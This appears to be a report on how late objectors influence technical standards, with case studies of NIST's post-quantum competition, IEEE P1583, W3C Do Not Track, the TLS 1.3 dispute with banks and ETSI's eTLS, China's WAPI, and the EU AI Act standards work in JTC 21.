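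The status of the person raising the objection mattered very little. An account called Doge Protocol (2022) brought the SIKE paper to the forum in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, the same day it found the paper. Readers didn't need to trust the account, or even Castryck and Decru, because the paper came with code they could run. At the IETF, by contrast, a familiar name noticeably improved a proposal's chances.

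NIST's procedure also made it easy to act on the evidence. An ordinary working group might have closed the question of security after four years, but NIST kept it open because the purpose of the later rounds was to find weaknesses. NIST made the final choice itself, so it did not need the designers' agreement. It could drop a broken candidate and select another, whereas a committee with a single draft has to repair it or start again.

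People had good reasons to look for weaknesses, too. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE, and Castryck and Decru's program did it in about six minutes. A successful attack on a leading candidate also makes a cryptographer's reputation. Beullens notes that progress against Rainbow seemed to have levelled off after 2008, until its entry in the competition encouraged more research. Rainbow may therefore have seemed safe partly because few people had seriously tried to break it.

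But inviting attacks does not guarantee that one will succeed in time. Castryck and Decru (2023) point out in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that the method behind SIKE dated from 2011. Earlier attacks had worked only in special cases, such as when a user kept the same key. If NIST had chosen SIKE in 2022 and the decisive attack had come five years later, companies would have had to replace it in products already on sale.

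In this competition, the evidence came late more than the people did. Beullens had been studying Rainbow for some time, and specialists like these don't have to learn how a committee works, as a fire service does. Still, a stranger with the same working code would have had the same effect.

### Voting machines and P1583

After the disputed US presidential election of 2000 discredited punch-card ballots, many officials wanted to replace them with touch-screen machines. In 2001 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) started Project 1583 (P1583) to write a standard for polling-place voting equipment. The project's chair, Herb Deutsch, worked for Election Systems & Software, a large voting-machine manufacturer.

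According to Deutsch (2003), in *P1583 IEEE Voting System Standard*, specialists built the draft by expanding the technical sections of the 2002 federal voting standard. Members voted on each section and revised it until it passed, and the group then combined the sections and balloted the whole document. By September 2003, the critics were therefore challenging text that the group had already approved section by section.

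Their main complaint was that the draft let manufacturers sell machines whose results nobody could check. Suppose a voter chooses Smith and the screen shows Smith, but a software fault stores a vote for Jones. A recount of the electronic records would count that vote for Jones again. Since 1993, the computer scientist Rebecca Mercuri had proposed that machines print each vote behind glass, where the voter could check it before casting it. Officials could then count the paper records.

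The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged IEEE to stop the ballot on the draft and asked the public to write in. It wanted the standard to include benchmarks for equipment that lets voters verify their votes. It also wanted a *performance standard*, which sets results that machines must achieve and tests for measuring them. EFF thought the P1583 working group had mostly written a *design standard*, which described how to configure the machines that manufacturers were already selling.

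EFF also complained about the procedure, including late notice of meetings and slow circulation of the current draft. The worst dispute came in a conference call on 16 September. The first agenda item was the approval of seven new members, including the computer scientists David Dill and Barbara Simons, both critics of the draft. Salon's *Another case of electronic vote-tampering?* (2003) reports that the group instead voted to open the ballot before admitting the newcomers, so they had no say in that decision. Simons and others tried to reopen it, but a motion to adjourn passed by one vote.

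A member on the other side, who did not want to be named, complained to Salon that the critics repeated themselves, grandstanded and seemed to want to take over the meetings. IEEE's Susan Tatiner, who helped committees with their procedures, said this much bitterness was not especially unusual.

Some of the critics' comments were also easy to reject. Mercuri proposed that machines should make no errors. If that was impossible, officials should be told the actual error rate, and any result within that margin should lead to a run-off election. The editing committee replied, "Not achievable by any known means." This addressed the demand for perfection but not the sensible request to disclose the error rate. Run-offs are a matter for election law, so an equipment committee could hardly have required one. If Mercuri had made the three proposals in separate comments, the committee might at least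 have accepted disclosure.

The IEEE draft lost by 13 votes to six on 22 September. According to EFF (2003), this also caused a simultaneous ballot of IEEE's wider membership to fail. Nearly 500 people had written to IEEE by then, and EFF credited the group with listening to its critics.

How much the letters contributed is uncertain. The group had kept some members out of the ballot, but that did not decide the result, because even seven more votes in favour would only have produced a tie. The people who rejected the draft already had voting rights, and some may have planned to vote no before the campaign began. A majority agreed to open the ballot on 16 September, but members can do that to collect comments without liking the text. The ballot drew more than 1,000 comments on many subjects, including paper records and the use of off-the-shelf hardware and software.

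The campaign probably improved the procedure. An EFF newsletter (2003) reports that at the next meeting, in Austin in October, the leaders responded to EFF's complaints point by point and promised to follow IEEE's rules. P1583 later set up special groups for paper records and other difficult subjects. In July 2004, it still hoped to have a new draft by the end of the summer.

IEEE appears never to have published the standard. Congress had created the federal Election Assistance Commission in 2002, and NIST's John Wack says in an interview with OpenElections' *In Good Company* (2014) that the commission and NIST then began producing voluntary federal guidelines. NIST later returned to IEEE for narrower work on data formats, such as an IEEE (2011) standard for sending blank ballots to voters electronically, mainly those in the armed forces and citizens overseas.

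The critics got part of what they wanted through the federal guidelines. A June 2005 draft included standards for paper records that voters can check, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, but it did not require every machine to produce them. The P1583 campaign does not deserve all the credit, because California was already considering a requirement for paper records and a bill in Congress proposed one for the whole country.

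### Do Not Track

Web browsers can send a "do not track" signal to the sites a person visits. The signal does not block anything, so it works only if websites and advertising networks respect it. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, set up a working group to decide how the signal should work and what a company receiving it should do.

The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which represents the main advertising trade associations, seems to have been involved in this group since about the time it started. When the DAA left in September 2013, it referred to more than two years of effort in its letter, which AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits Do Not Track Group* reproduces. If that account is right, the dates do not really support the common description of the advertising industry as having joined late and derailed the group. The DAA's most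 important proposal did come late, though, in the summer of 2013.

The group had been discussing limits on behavioural advertising, which selects ads based on a person's browsing history. The DAA's proposal would only have required companies receiving the signal to remove identifying details from some of their data. They would have had to stop keeping the exact addresses of the pages someone visited, but they could still have recorded the person's interest in travel, for example, and chosen ads to match. People who did not want such ads would have had to opt out separately through the industry's own system.

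Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) says that the DAA was responding to the growing number of people sending the signal. Advertisers would lose more money by respecting the signal as more people used it, so agreeing became more expensive while the group was still negotiating, much as it does for a firm that starts building products during drafting.

The co-chairs rejected the proposal in July 2013, after nearly two years of discussion, thousands of emails and eight meetings in person. According to MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative*, they said it conflicted with the group's "chartered aims and the weight of group consensus". They also mentioned warnings that people who chose not to be tracked would be confused if the tracking continued. In effect, the DAA was asking the group to change its scope close to the end.

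Each side blamed the other for the deadlock. The DAA said it had acted in good faith and contributed significant resources, and that the group could no longer produce a workable solution. Computerworld's *W3C rejects ad industry attempt hijack do not track specs* presented the proposal as an attempt to take over the specification. Justin Brookman, a privacy advocate in the group, had argued for a compromise that would let advertising continue but greatly reduce the data companies collected (*How Do Not Track Can Save the Online Ad Industry*). Softpedia's *Do Not Track Is Dead as Ad Industry Group Quits Talk* reported that privacy advocates were losing patience too, and that several had already left.

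The DAA's departure did not formally stop the work. Some of the trade associations it represented stayed. W3C appointed Brookman and Carl Cargill of Adobe as new co-chairs and said the group would proceed to last call. But the industry still did not want to respect the signal. IAPP's *Do Not Track 2.0* reports that the group later changed the specification to support different sets of compliance rules. This made the technical part easier to agree on, but it meant that the same signal could require different things of two companies. W3C closed the group in January 2019 without a finished standard because too few companies had adopted the specification.

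The advertisers' refusal probably explains most of this outcome, but their presence in the group explains much less. If they had never joined, the others might have finished a strict standard in a year, but advertising networks would still have been free to ignore it. A law requiring companies to respect the signal would have weakened the advertisers' position far more than excluding them from meetings.

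### Proving a defect and withholding agreement

A proven defect remains a problem even if the person who found it loses interest. SIKE would still have been broken if Castryck and Decru had stopped working on it in August 2022. Withholding agreement works only while the objector keeps it up and the others need its support. When the DAA left, it gave up its influence over the text but could still affect whether the standard would be used, because the companies it represented ran much of the advertising.

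A committee can often distinguish a technical flaw from a disagreement about what the standard should do by asking whether someone who dislikes the objector could confirm the objection. A rival cryptographer could run the attack on SIKE and get the same key. No such test could establish whether "do not track" should permit ads based on general interests, because the two sides disagreed about what the signal should guarantee. More evidence about users' expectations might have helped, but it would not have made the advertisers willing to lose the revenue.

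In the voting machine dispute, computer scientists had good evidence that some machines were insecure. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities published a critical report on a Diebold voting system in July 2003, and a later review for the state of Maryland found the system "at a high risk of compromise". But this evidence was about a machine rather than the draft P1583 was voting on. The critics could have made a stronger case by putting the Diebold system through the draft's own tests. If the system had passed, even the manufacturers would have found it hard to argue that the tests were good enough.

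Such a result would have shown that the draft needed changing, but not what the change should be. Deutsch's slides list the drawbacks of stricter requirements, including more expensive equipment, longer testing, extra complexity on election day and the risk of breaking a system that works. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the benefits of a paper record outweigh them. The fire service would have the same difficulty if its tests showed that the hub fails in one fire out of 200. The committee could check the number but would still have to decide whether that failure rate is acceptable.

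Of these methods, decisive evidence has the best record of improving a standard, though at NIST it did so by removing bad candidates rather than repairing them. A no vote only creates an opportunity to revise the draft. The P1583 group used that opportunity to start work on paper records, but apparently never produced text that enough members would accept. Prolonged disagreement can lead to a compromise if the sides want compatible things, but in the Do Not Track group it mostly led to vaguer requirements and people leaving.

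Stopping a draft can still be worthwhile if the draft is worse than having no new standard, and the critics of P1583 believed it was. They expected governments to adopt it, which could have given insecure machines official approval for years. But its defeat left the 2002 federal standard in force, which did not require a paper record either. States could keep buying the same machines, with $3.8 billion of federal money available to modernise their voting systems. The advertisers were much better off, because without a Do Not Track standard they could carry on as before.

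## What happens when a committee refuses a late request?

A latecomer whose request fails can give up, come back with a smaller request, manage without the standard or take the proposal to another standards body. A group of American financial firms tried most of these after September 2016, when they asked the IETF to change TLS 1.3. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and version 1.3 was then on its 15th draft. The reasons for the refusal are unusually easy to follow because the IETF's mailing list is public.

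### What the banks asked for

The request came from BITS, the technology policy division of the trade association Financial Services Roundtable. BITS represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. On 22 September, its programme manager, Andrew Kennedy, told the TLS working group he had recently learned that the group was removing RSA key exchange. He asked the group to delay last call until it had adopted a workable solution for firms that depended on this method.

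Two computers using TLS must first agree on a secret key. In RSA key exchange, the browser makes up a secret and encrypts it with the server's public key, so only someone with the server's private key can read it. A bank can copy that private key to a monitoring device and send the device a copy of all its traffic. The device can then decrypt all the traffic without slowing the connection.

Banks decrypted traffic to look for malware, fraud and stolen data. The law also requires them to keep readable records of what brokers and certain other employees write. When a transaction failed in a large data centre, engineers decrypted recorded traffic to find out where. Kennedy warned that without decryption they would have to guess, and outages would last unacceptably long.

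A thief who steals the private key can decrypt everything the monitoring device can, including five years of a bank's traffic if the thief has recorded it. *Forward secrecy* means that stealing a long-term key does not expose earlier connections. TLS 1.3 achieves this with Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which both sides use a new secret for each connection.

To take an example with very small numbers, suppose both sides publicly agree to use 5 and 23. The browser picks the secret 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The server picks the secret 3, divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The browser then divides 10⁷ by 23, and the server divides 17³ by 23. Both get a remainder of 14, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 17 and 10, but with numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to work out the secrets from these on an ordinary computer.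 The browser and server delete their secrets afterwards, so nobody can steal them later.

The banks wanted to use a stored key to read recorded traffic, which forward secrecy is designed to prevent, so the group could not have granted their request just by adding a sentence to the standard.

### How the working group replied

Kenny Paterson (2016), a cryptographer, rejected BITS's request because the group was trying to build a more secure internet. He gave that reason before adding that BITS was "a bit late to the party", since the group had removed RSA key exchange about a dozen drafts earlier. Another participant agreed that the request was late but doubted that the timing affected the outcome. He offered to help write a draft if BITS could find a solution that kept forward secrecy.

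The next day Rich Salz of Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, wrote that RSA key exchange was not coming back and that nothing had ever stopped the affected companies from joining the mailing list. He thought their debugging problems were trivial next to governments recording almost everyone's traffic. BITS replied that it was not asking for RSA key exchange back, but wanted the group to recognise that removing it would harm large, heavily regulated companies. In *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, the draft's editor, Rescorla (2016), responded by suggesting that BITS describe what it needed without reference to any particular protocol.

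Not everyone in finance agreed with BITS. Tony Arcieri, who worked at a payments company, asked where it had been "2+ years ago". He argued that a requirement to use TLS 1.3 was a long way off, because the card industry had decided only the year before to abandon TLS 1.0, which was then 16 years old. In BITS's *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016), Kennedy answered that a newly discovered weakness could force the card industry to move much sooner.

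Arcieri's point that the banks could keep using TLS 1.2 inside their data centres for years probably made their request easier to refuse, because refusal would not immediately shut down their monitoring. A latecomer who can stay on the old version has a less urgent case than one whose products will stop working.

Much of the argument was about whether the banks could monitor traffic another way. The table combines objections from BITS and its allies with replies from the mailing list and the EFF.

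| Alternative | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Save the key of each connection | A large firm would have billions of keys to manage and deliver to its tools in real time. | The firm already stores the recorded traffic, which takes up far more space than the keys. |
| Put proxies in the network that decrypt traffic and encrypt it again | Each proxy adds cost, delay and another thing that can fail. | Many companies already decrypt traffic at a gateway. |
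| Monitor employees' computers | The person under supervision controls the computer and may disable the monitoring. | Financial firms already lock down their employees' computers. |
| Keep logs on the servers | Programmers cannot predict every problem that a log should record. | Logs can leave out passwords and other data that nobody should keep. |

The objections are plausible, but BITS did not quantify them in its letter. In a later thread, *the IETF participant choice* (2018), one participant was still asking for the analysis behind the claim that alternatives were too expensive. A comparison of two or three methods in a real data centre would have given the group something to check, and might also have shown that the banks were wrong.

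### The static Diffie-Hellman proposal

Hugo Krawczyk, a cryptographer in the IETF, first told BITS that it could choose not to use forward secrecy if that was the problem. Brown (2016) quotes this in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* and asks whether weakening encryption to catch dishonest insiders would help other insiders do more damage. Krawczyk also suggested a technical compromise, static Diffie-Hellman, which became the banks' main proposal.

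In this version the server uses the same secret for every connection. In the example above, it would always use 3 and send 10. A monitoring device that also knows 3 can take the browser's 17, calculate 17³ and get the shared key, 14, and the browser needs no new software.

Green (2016) published a first draft of *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* on 31 October, less than six weeks after the BITS letter. On 15 November, Fenter and Witty (2016), in *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center*, asked the IETF to include a solution of this kind in the main TLS 1.3 specification. They said that health care, retail and government had the same problem as finance, and that equipment makers would support a solution only if it was part of an IETF standard.

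In a fuller draft in July 2017, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3*, Green, Droms and colleagues (2017) proposed keeping forward secrecy for internet connections and using static keys only inside a company's network. A central key manager would give each key to the servers and the authorised monitoring devices. They described this as a "deliberate weakening" of some security properties and advised companies to replace the keys regularly.

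The main objection was that nobody could restrict the method to data centres. A public website could also use it to let a third party read its visitors' traffic. Supporters replied that anyone who connects twice can detect a server that always sends 10. Slides from the IETF (2017) present the proposal as harm reduction and list this detectability as an advantage over other options. Detectability only partly answers the objection, because ordinary browser users do not compare the numbers a server sends them.

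At a meeting in Prague that month, the chairs asked participants to hum for or against working on the problem, and the room was evenly split (Housley, 2017). This was much more support than in the first replies, but it was not rough consensus. Russ Housley, a co-author of the draft and former chair of the IETF, thought that more people might accept an extension that both client and server had to agree to. In October, Housley and Droms (2017) proposed one in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*.

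This addressed the complaint that a server could secretly give up its visitors' privacy, but it did not persuade the strongest opponents. Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin wanted the item taken off the next meeting's agenda, and collected critical messages from more than a dozen participants to support his case. Co-chair Salowey (2018) refused in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted*, because the Prague meeting had not agreed to stop discussing the subject.

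The group debated the extension in London on 19 March 2018. Minutes from the IETF (2018) record several objections:

- The client would agree to share its key but would not know who received it.
- Governments might force operators to hand over keys.
- Nobody had analysed the extension as thoroughly as TLS 1.3 itself.
- Two computers under the same company's control could arrange access between themselves, without a new feature in the protocol.

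To find a way forward, Kathleen Moriarty asked whether the authors could limit the extension to connections between servers in a data centre. They declined because in some companies the client, such as a payment terminal in a shop, was outside the data centre. Their answer was honest, but it weakened their assurance that the method would stay inside private networks. The narrower version might have failed too, though it would have answered the most common objection. The final hum showed no consensus to adopt the extension.

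### Was lateness the reason?

Lateness annoyed people and gave them a convenient argument. Work on the banks' problem also took time away from finishing TLS 1.3. Salz objected to the timing at one point, suggesting that the proposal be put on hold for a year or two after the new version was done.

But the group did accept late changes that it supported. By November 2017, 14 months after the BITS letter, tests had found that some network equipment was breaking TLS 1.3 connections. Minutes from the IETF (2017) show strong support for changing the protocol to reduce the failures to the level of earlier versions. David Benjamin presented measurements from Chrome. The changes solved a problem almost everyone wanted to solve and did not affect forward secrecy.

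By the London meeting, the banks' request was no longer late in the usual sense, because they were proposing an optional extension in a separate document, which the group could have worked on after publishing TLS 1.3. The opponents who spoke in London mostly objected to what the extension would do, so the later refusals were based mainly on the proposal's merits.

It is unclear whether the banks would have succeeded if they had come in 2014. The group discussed removing RSA key exchange at a meeting in London on 4 March that year. According to minutes from the IETF (2014), many people hummed for removal and nobody hummed to keep it, although one participant had warned that removal would cause trouble for very small implementations. Three weeks later, the chairs invited objections on the mailing list until 11 April. Salowey (2014) confirmed the decision on 26 April in *Confirming Consensus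 on removing RSA key Transport from TLS 1.3*.

Threatpost's *TLS 1.3 Working Group Has Consensus to Deprecate RSA Key Transport* reported the decision at the time and quoted Salowey as saying that the consensus could still change. A bank's security staff could have read this in the trade press, but they may well have missed it, since few banks had a reason to follow a protocol that was years from completion. *Strengthening Internet Security and Accommodating Data Center Requirements* (2017), a personal post on the IETF's blog, points out that the people who implement protocols often learn about changes close to publication.

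The banks would have had one advantage in 2014, because RSA key exchange was part of existing versions of TLS and the group needed rough consensus to remove it. If the banks had brought enough people to split the room evenly, as happened later in Prague, the chairs would have found it hard to declare that consensus. By 2016 the banks themselves needed consensus, because they were asking the group to add something.

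Even so, the banks would probably have lost. The group had several reasons for the removal besides forward secrecy, including a simpler protocol that was easier to analyse. Concern about surveillance was very high in 2014, and other IETF work was moving the same way. A February draft of HTTP/2, the new version of the web's main protocol, already required forward secrecy. The banks would also have had to turn a hum with no opposition into a serious disagreement within weeks.

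An earlier request probably would not have kept RSA key exchange in the standard, but it might have achieved something smaller. The group had not yet settled the details of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and the banks would have had somewhat more bargaining power. They could have asked for guidance on reusing keys in private networks, or started work on a standard way to export those keys. They would also have had two more years to replace their monitoring equipment.

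### Going to ETSI

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, was more receptive. The EFF reports that BITS took the proposal there and that ETSI had been working on its own version since 2017, before the final refusal in London. Tony Rutkowski, who followed the London meeting remotely and later co-wrote an ETSI white paper on the subject, concluded in *the IETF participant choice* that the IETF would not take on the work, just as it had declined many similar proposals over the decades.

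In October 2018, two months after the IETF published TLS 1.3, ETSI released a specification called Enterprise TLS, or eTLS, which used a static Diffie-Hellman key on the server. ETSI (2018) said that industry needed eTLS to detect attacks, fix faults and comply with the law, and that without it users might have to go back to older, less secure protocols. Unlike the IETF draft of July 2017, eTLS used the server's certificate to tell the client that someone could decrypt the connection.

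The IETF's two security area directors protested on 5 December, mainly about the name, which the IETF (2018) thought would mislead people about the security of both protocols. ETSI had written in August 2017 that it did not plan to use the name TLS for this work. The directors also argued that a static key violated the assumptions behind TLS 1.3, and that ETSI had no right to reserve the web address "/etls/keys" on other people's sites.

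The IETF was now the latecomer, because it learned of the specification only after publication. It had the partial success typical of latecomers. ETSI agreed to rename the protocol Enterprise Transport Security (ETS) and to register a proper address, but defended the design (ETSI, 2019). A revised version with the new name appeared in March 2019.

According to the EFF, ETSI also asked NIST to delay its guidelines on TLS 1.3 and recommend eTLS instead. In guidelines issued that year, NIST still told US federal agencies to support TLS 1.3 by January 2024.

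### How companies monitor traffic now

There seem to be no public figures on how many companies use ETS. A white paper by Rutkowski and Eriksson (2021), in *Redefining Network Security*, has a section on implementations, but software support does not show wide use. Outside researchers would also have trouble counting, because the protocol is meant for private networks they cannot scan. ETSI is still extending this work. It published *Quantum-Safe Enterprise Transport Security (QSETS)* (2026) in June, which suggests that at least some members still want the protocol.

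Companies can deal with the problem in several other ways, such as keeping TLS 1.2 on internal connections, using proxies, or having each server send its connection keys to the monitoring tools. NIST's cybersecurity centre, which presented a project on the subject in Prague, later worked with equipment suppliers to demonstrate solutions for TLS 1.3. These included exported connection keys, proxies and Diffie-Hellman keys that servers reuse for a limited time.

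The last of these is close to what the IETF had refused to standardise. As noted in the 2017 blog post, companies could deploy static keys without the IETF's approval, since only the server and the monitoring tools needed to change. The refusal therefore did not stop the practice, but keeping it out of the main standard gave suppliers less reason to build it into every product.

The alternatives also suggest that BITS overstated its case in 2016 when it called them immature or nonexistent. But it was partly right at the time, because suppliers needed years to develop and test them. The banks could wait because TLS 1.2 remained available.

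### China's WAPI

China had much more power than the banks when an international committee rejected its wireless security standard, WAPI. The original security method for Wi-Fi had serious flaws, and by 2003 the IEEE was working on a replacement called 802.11i. That May, China published WAPI as a national standard, then announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use it. Its encryption method was secret, and foreign manufacturers could obtain it only through a few Chinese companies. The United States objected strongly, and China suspended the requirement in April 2004. The IEEE approved 802.11i two months later.

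Both designs then went to ISO and IEC through the fast track for finished documents. In March 2006 the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China appealed unsuccessfully, accusing the IEEE of unfair tactics. A second attempt a few years later did not produce an international standard either.

Although the national bodies considered WAPI and 802.11i in the same period, WAPI was late to the market, because manufacturers around the world were already selling products with 802.11i. Many countries also had little reason to approve a second method that did the same job and did not work with existing equipment. China kept WAPI's encryption method secret until January 2006, about two months before the ballot closed, so other countries had little time to examine it.

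After the rejection, China could still create demand at home, as it did for TD-SCDMA. From about 2009, its regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and manufacturers including Apple added it. The phones still supported ordinary Wi-Fi security, so WAPI became an extra feature for one country rather than a replacement. BITS had no comparable power over browser makers or equipment suppliers, but it needed less power over them because static keys work with an unmodified browser.

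### What a rival standard gains and costs

The main benefit of a rival standard is a common text for suppliers to build to. A bank can buy its key manager from one company and its monitoring tools from another, and expect them to work together. It can also show an auditor a published specification instead of a method its own engineers invented. These benefits are worth having even if few other organisations use the standard.

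A latecomer that moves to a new committee or standards body also becomes an early participant there. At the IETF, BITS and its allies had to persuade a sceptical group to reopen its work, whereas ETSI had members who wanted a solution and could set the scope to fit it. Qualcomm gained a similar advantage when the TIA created a separate committee for CDMA, while staying within the same standards body and keeping access to the same industry.

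One drawback is a loss of credibility. Cryptographers had studied TLS 1.3 in detail, but ETS changed an important assumption, so some of that work did not apply to it. ETS also lost the TLS name and drew some determined critics, including the EFF, which called it "Extra Terrible Security". A cautious bank might prefer a less convenient method that its security staff do not have to defend.

Supporters of a variant also have to maintain it. Whenever the main protocol changes, they have to decide whether to follow and then do the work themselves, as ETSI has had to do for quantum-safe encryption. A firm that gets a small option into the main standard can leave most of this work to others.

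As with CDMA, some of the harm may fall on other people. If a public website used ETS, by mistake or on purpose, a single stolen key could expose all the traffic it had protected. The notice in the certificate helps only if the visitor's software checks for it.

Leaving makes the most sense when the proposal can work without the main group's cooperation. Static keys meet this condition because a company can control both the server and the monitoring device. Writing a stricter standard elsewhere would not have helped the privacy advocates in the Do Not Track dispute, because it would still have worked only if advertisers followed it.

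## What can latecomers still change in the European AI Act standards?

The European AI standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and law enforcement. Latecomers who object to these standards have to persuade either JTC 21 or the European Commission. The banks could take their proposal from the IETF to ETSI, but a similar move would be of little use here because even a better text from another body would not give providers the presumption of conformity.

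JTC 21 has been working since June 2021 and is far behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had completed only one of the standards the Commission wanted. The delays have helped latecomers, because several drafts have stayed open long after they were due.

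### Where the standards stand

The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management, and a latecomer can now only ask for changes in its next edition. (The prefix "EN" marks an approved European Standard and "prEN" a draft.) It covers how a provider of high-risk AI organises its work, including how it monitors its systems after selling them. The working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert (2026) gives 12 July. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026.

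The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went to public enquiry in May 2026. Even if eight weeks of translation came first, the 12-week enquiry should have closed by mid-October. Someone who missed it can no longer comment in the ordinary way, but can still join a mirror committee and support someone else's comment.

JTC 21 has reorganised its work on trustworthiness. In December 2025, ETUC expected two drafts to go to enquiry within weeks. Part 1 covered logging (the records a system keeps of its own operation), transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part still in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. Its list of major standards included no separate part on accuracy and robustness. When a committee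 divides up a draft like this, it has to decide again what each part covers, so newcomers may have more room to influence the standards than the original timetable suggested.

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported step | Point of entry in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Citation in October 2026 | Next edition |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Start of the enquiry procedure in May 2026 | Mirror committee, while JTC 21 deals with the result |
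| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Division into three parts by July 2026 | Working group or mirror committee, then the enquiry |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Major redraft in late 2025; still in development in July 2026 | Working group or mirror committee, then the enquiry |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft due around the start of 2026; still in development in July | Working group or mirror committee, then the enquiry |
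| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Working draft due around the start of 2026; still in development in July | Offer of missing text, then the enquiry |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned for February 2026; still in development in July | Working group or mirror committee, then the enquiry |

A newcomer should ask their national standards body straight away whether the enquiry on any of the last five drafts has opened. The dataset draft seemed the most open to newcomers at the end of 2025, when ETUC reported that the group working on it needed more contributions. The draft covers how to measure whether data are representative, complete and correct, so a statistician with no committee experience could have contributed usefully.

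JTC 21 also does not directly control some of the relevant work. ISO and IEC lead a separate standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, whose enquiry was due to close on 10 February 2026. A latecomer who cares about what AI systems record may need to follow both JTC 21 and the ISO/IEC committee.

### How much time the postponement adds

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start date depend on whether standards and other support were available. On 29 May 2026 the Council and the Parliament adopted a law that delayed the start, partly because standards were missing. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

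The effect on latecomers differs from draft to draft. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 about five months after its enquiry closed, and the Commission cited it almost nine months after the close. If the enquiry on risk management closed in mid-October 2026 and the draft moves at the same pace, CEN and CENELEC will approve it around March 2027 and the Commission will cite it in July. That is nearly five months before the first rules apply, so the committee has some time to consider comments properly.

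The drafts that had not reached enquiry have much less time to spare. EN 18286 took a year to get from the working group's agreement to citation. At that pace, a draft needs an agreed text by about 14 October 2026 to be cited by 14 October 2027, and by 2 December 2026 to be cited just in time for the first rules. Any trustworthiness, data or bias draft that misses the December date will be late unless it is processed faster than EN 18286 was. The committee is likely to save time on comments, since it controls how long it spends on them. At its November 2025 plenary, it had already adopted a calendar that set strict limits on that stage.

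The timetable could slip again. JTC 21 had aimed to finish the risk management draft by mid-December 2025, but the enquiry draft is dated May 2026. A latecomer who treated every published date as final would have given up too early several times. But relying on another delay is risky, because a draft can go to enquiry soon after a working group agrees on it.

### The acceleration of October 2025

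The boards that supervise CEN and CENELEC's committees adopted exceptional measures for JTC 21 at a meeting from 14 to 16 October 2025. They wanted the main standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They made two changes that matter to latecomers.

First, they asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The group would then send each draft to the responsible working group "for information and final comments". Newcomers therefore could not join the drafting group. Even experts with a seat in the working group, who could previously have helped write the text, would mostly be reacting to one that others had finished.

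Second, the boards allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote after a positive public enquiry, which committees can sometimes do anyway, and to defer comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard. If a country submitted a sound correction, the committee could therefore publish the uncorrected text without having to identify a flaw in the proposal.

Two weeks earlier, the boards had also stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects that did not directly support the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the committee has dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. A latecomer whose subject does not fit any existing draft therefore cannot easily start a separate project.

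Several members of JTC 21 objected, particularly to the smaller group of drafters and the shortened procedure. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, reports their warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. According to CMS, the drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are among the subjects members had found hardest to agree on. If people disagree about what counts as unfair bias, a smaller group can write a text faster, but the disagreement will probably come back when the others read it.

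CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted their institutional partners and the four organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses. They added that each working group would still see the drafts before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone. According to ETUC, JTC 21's chair also took the experts' concerns into account when drawing up a plan for applying the measures.

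The enquiry is a weaker safeguard than this reply suggests. People can still comment, but if the committee defers their comments, they can influence only whether countries approve the first edition. CEN-CENELEC have a better argument against further delay. If no standard exists when the rules start to apply, each provider has to work out how to comply on its own, which would probably be hardest for small companies.

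The Commission supported the acceleration and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A closed drafting group does little to relieve that shortage unless the experts already active have time to spare. Letting the group invite newcomers with particular skills, such as testing for bias, would have made more sense, even if it kept the membership small.

So far the acceleration has not produced much. EN 18286 appeared in time, but its working group had agreed on the text the day the boards' meeting began, so the measures cannot have sped up the drafting. It is unclear whether JTC 21 deferred the enquiry comments on that standard. The five months between enquiry and approval would have been enough to deal with at least some of them, although translation and the Commission's checks may have taken much of that time.

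### Following a late comment on risk management

The draft on risk management best illustrates what these measures mean in practice. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a process in which providers identify how an AI system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They then estimate how likely and severe each harm is, reduce the risks and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers must set objective criteria for that decision, but the draft does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Annex C gives guidance on setting criteria for fundamental rights, but it is informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

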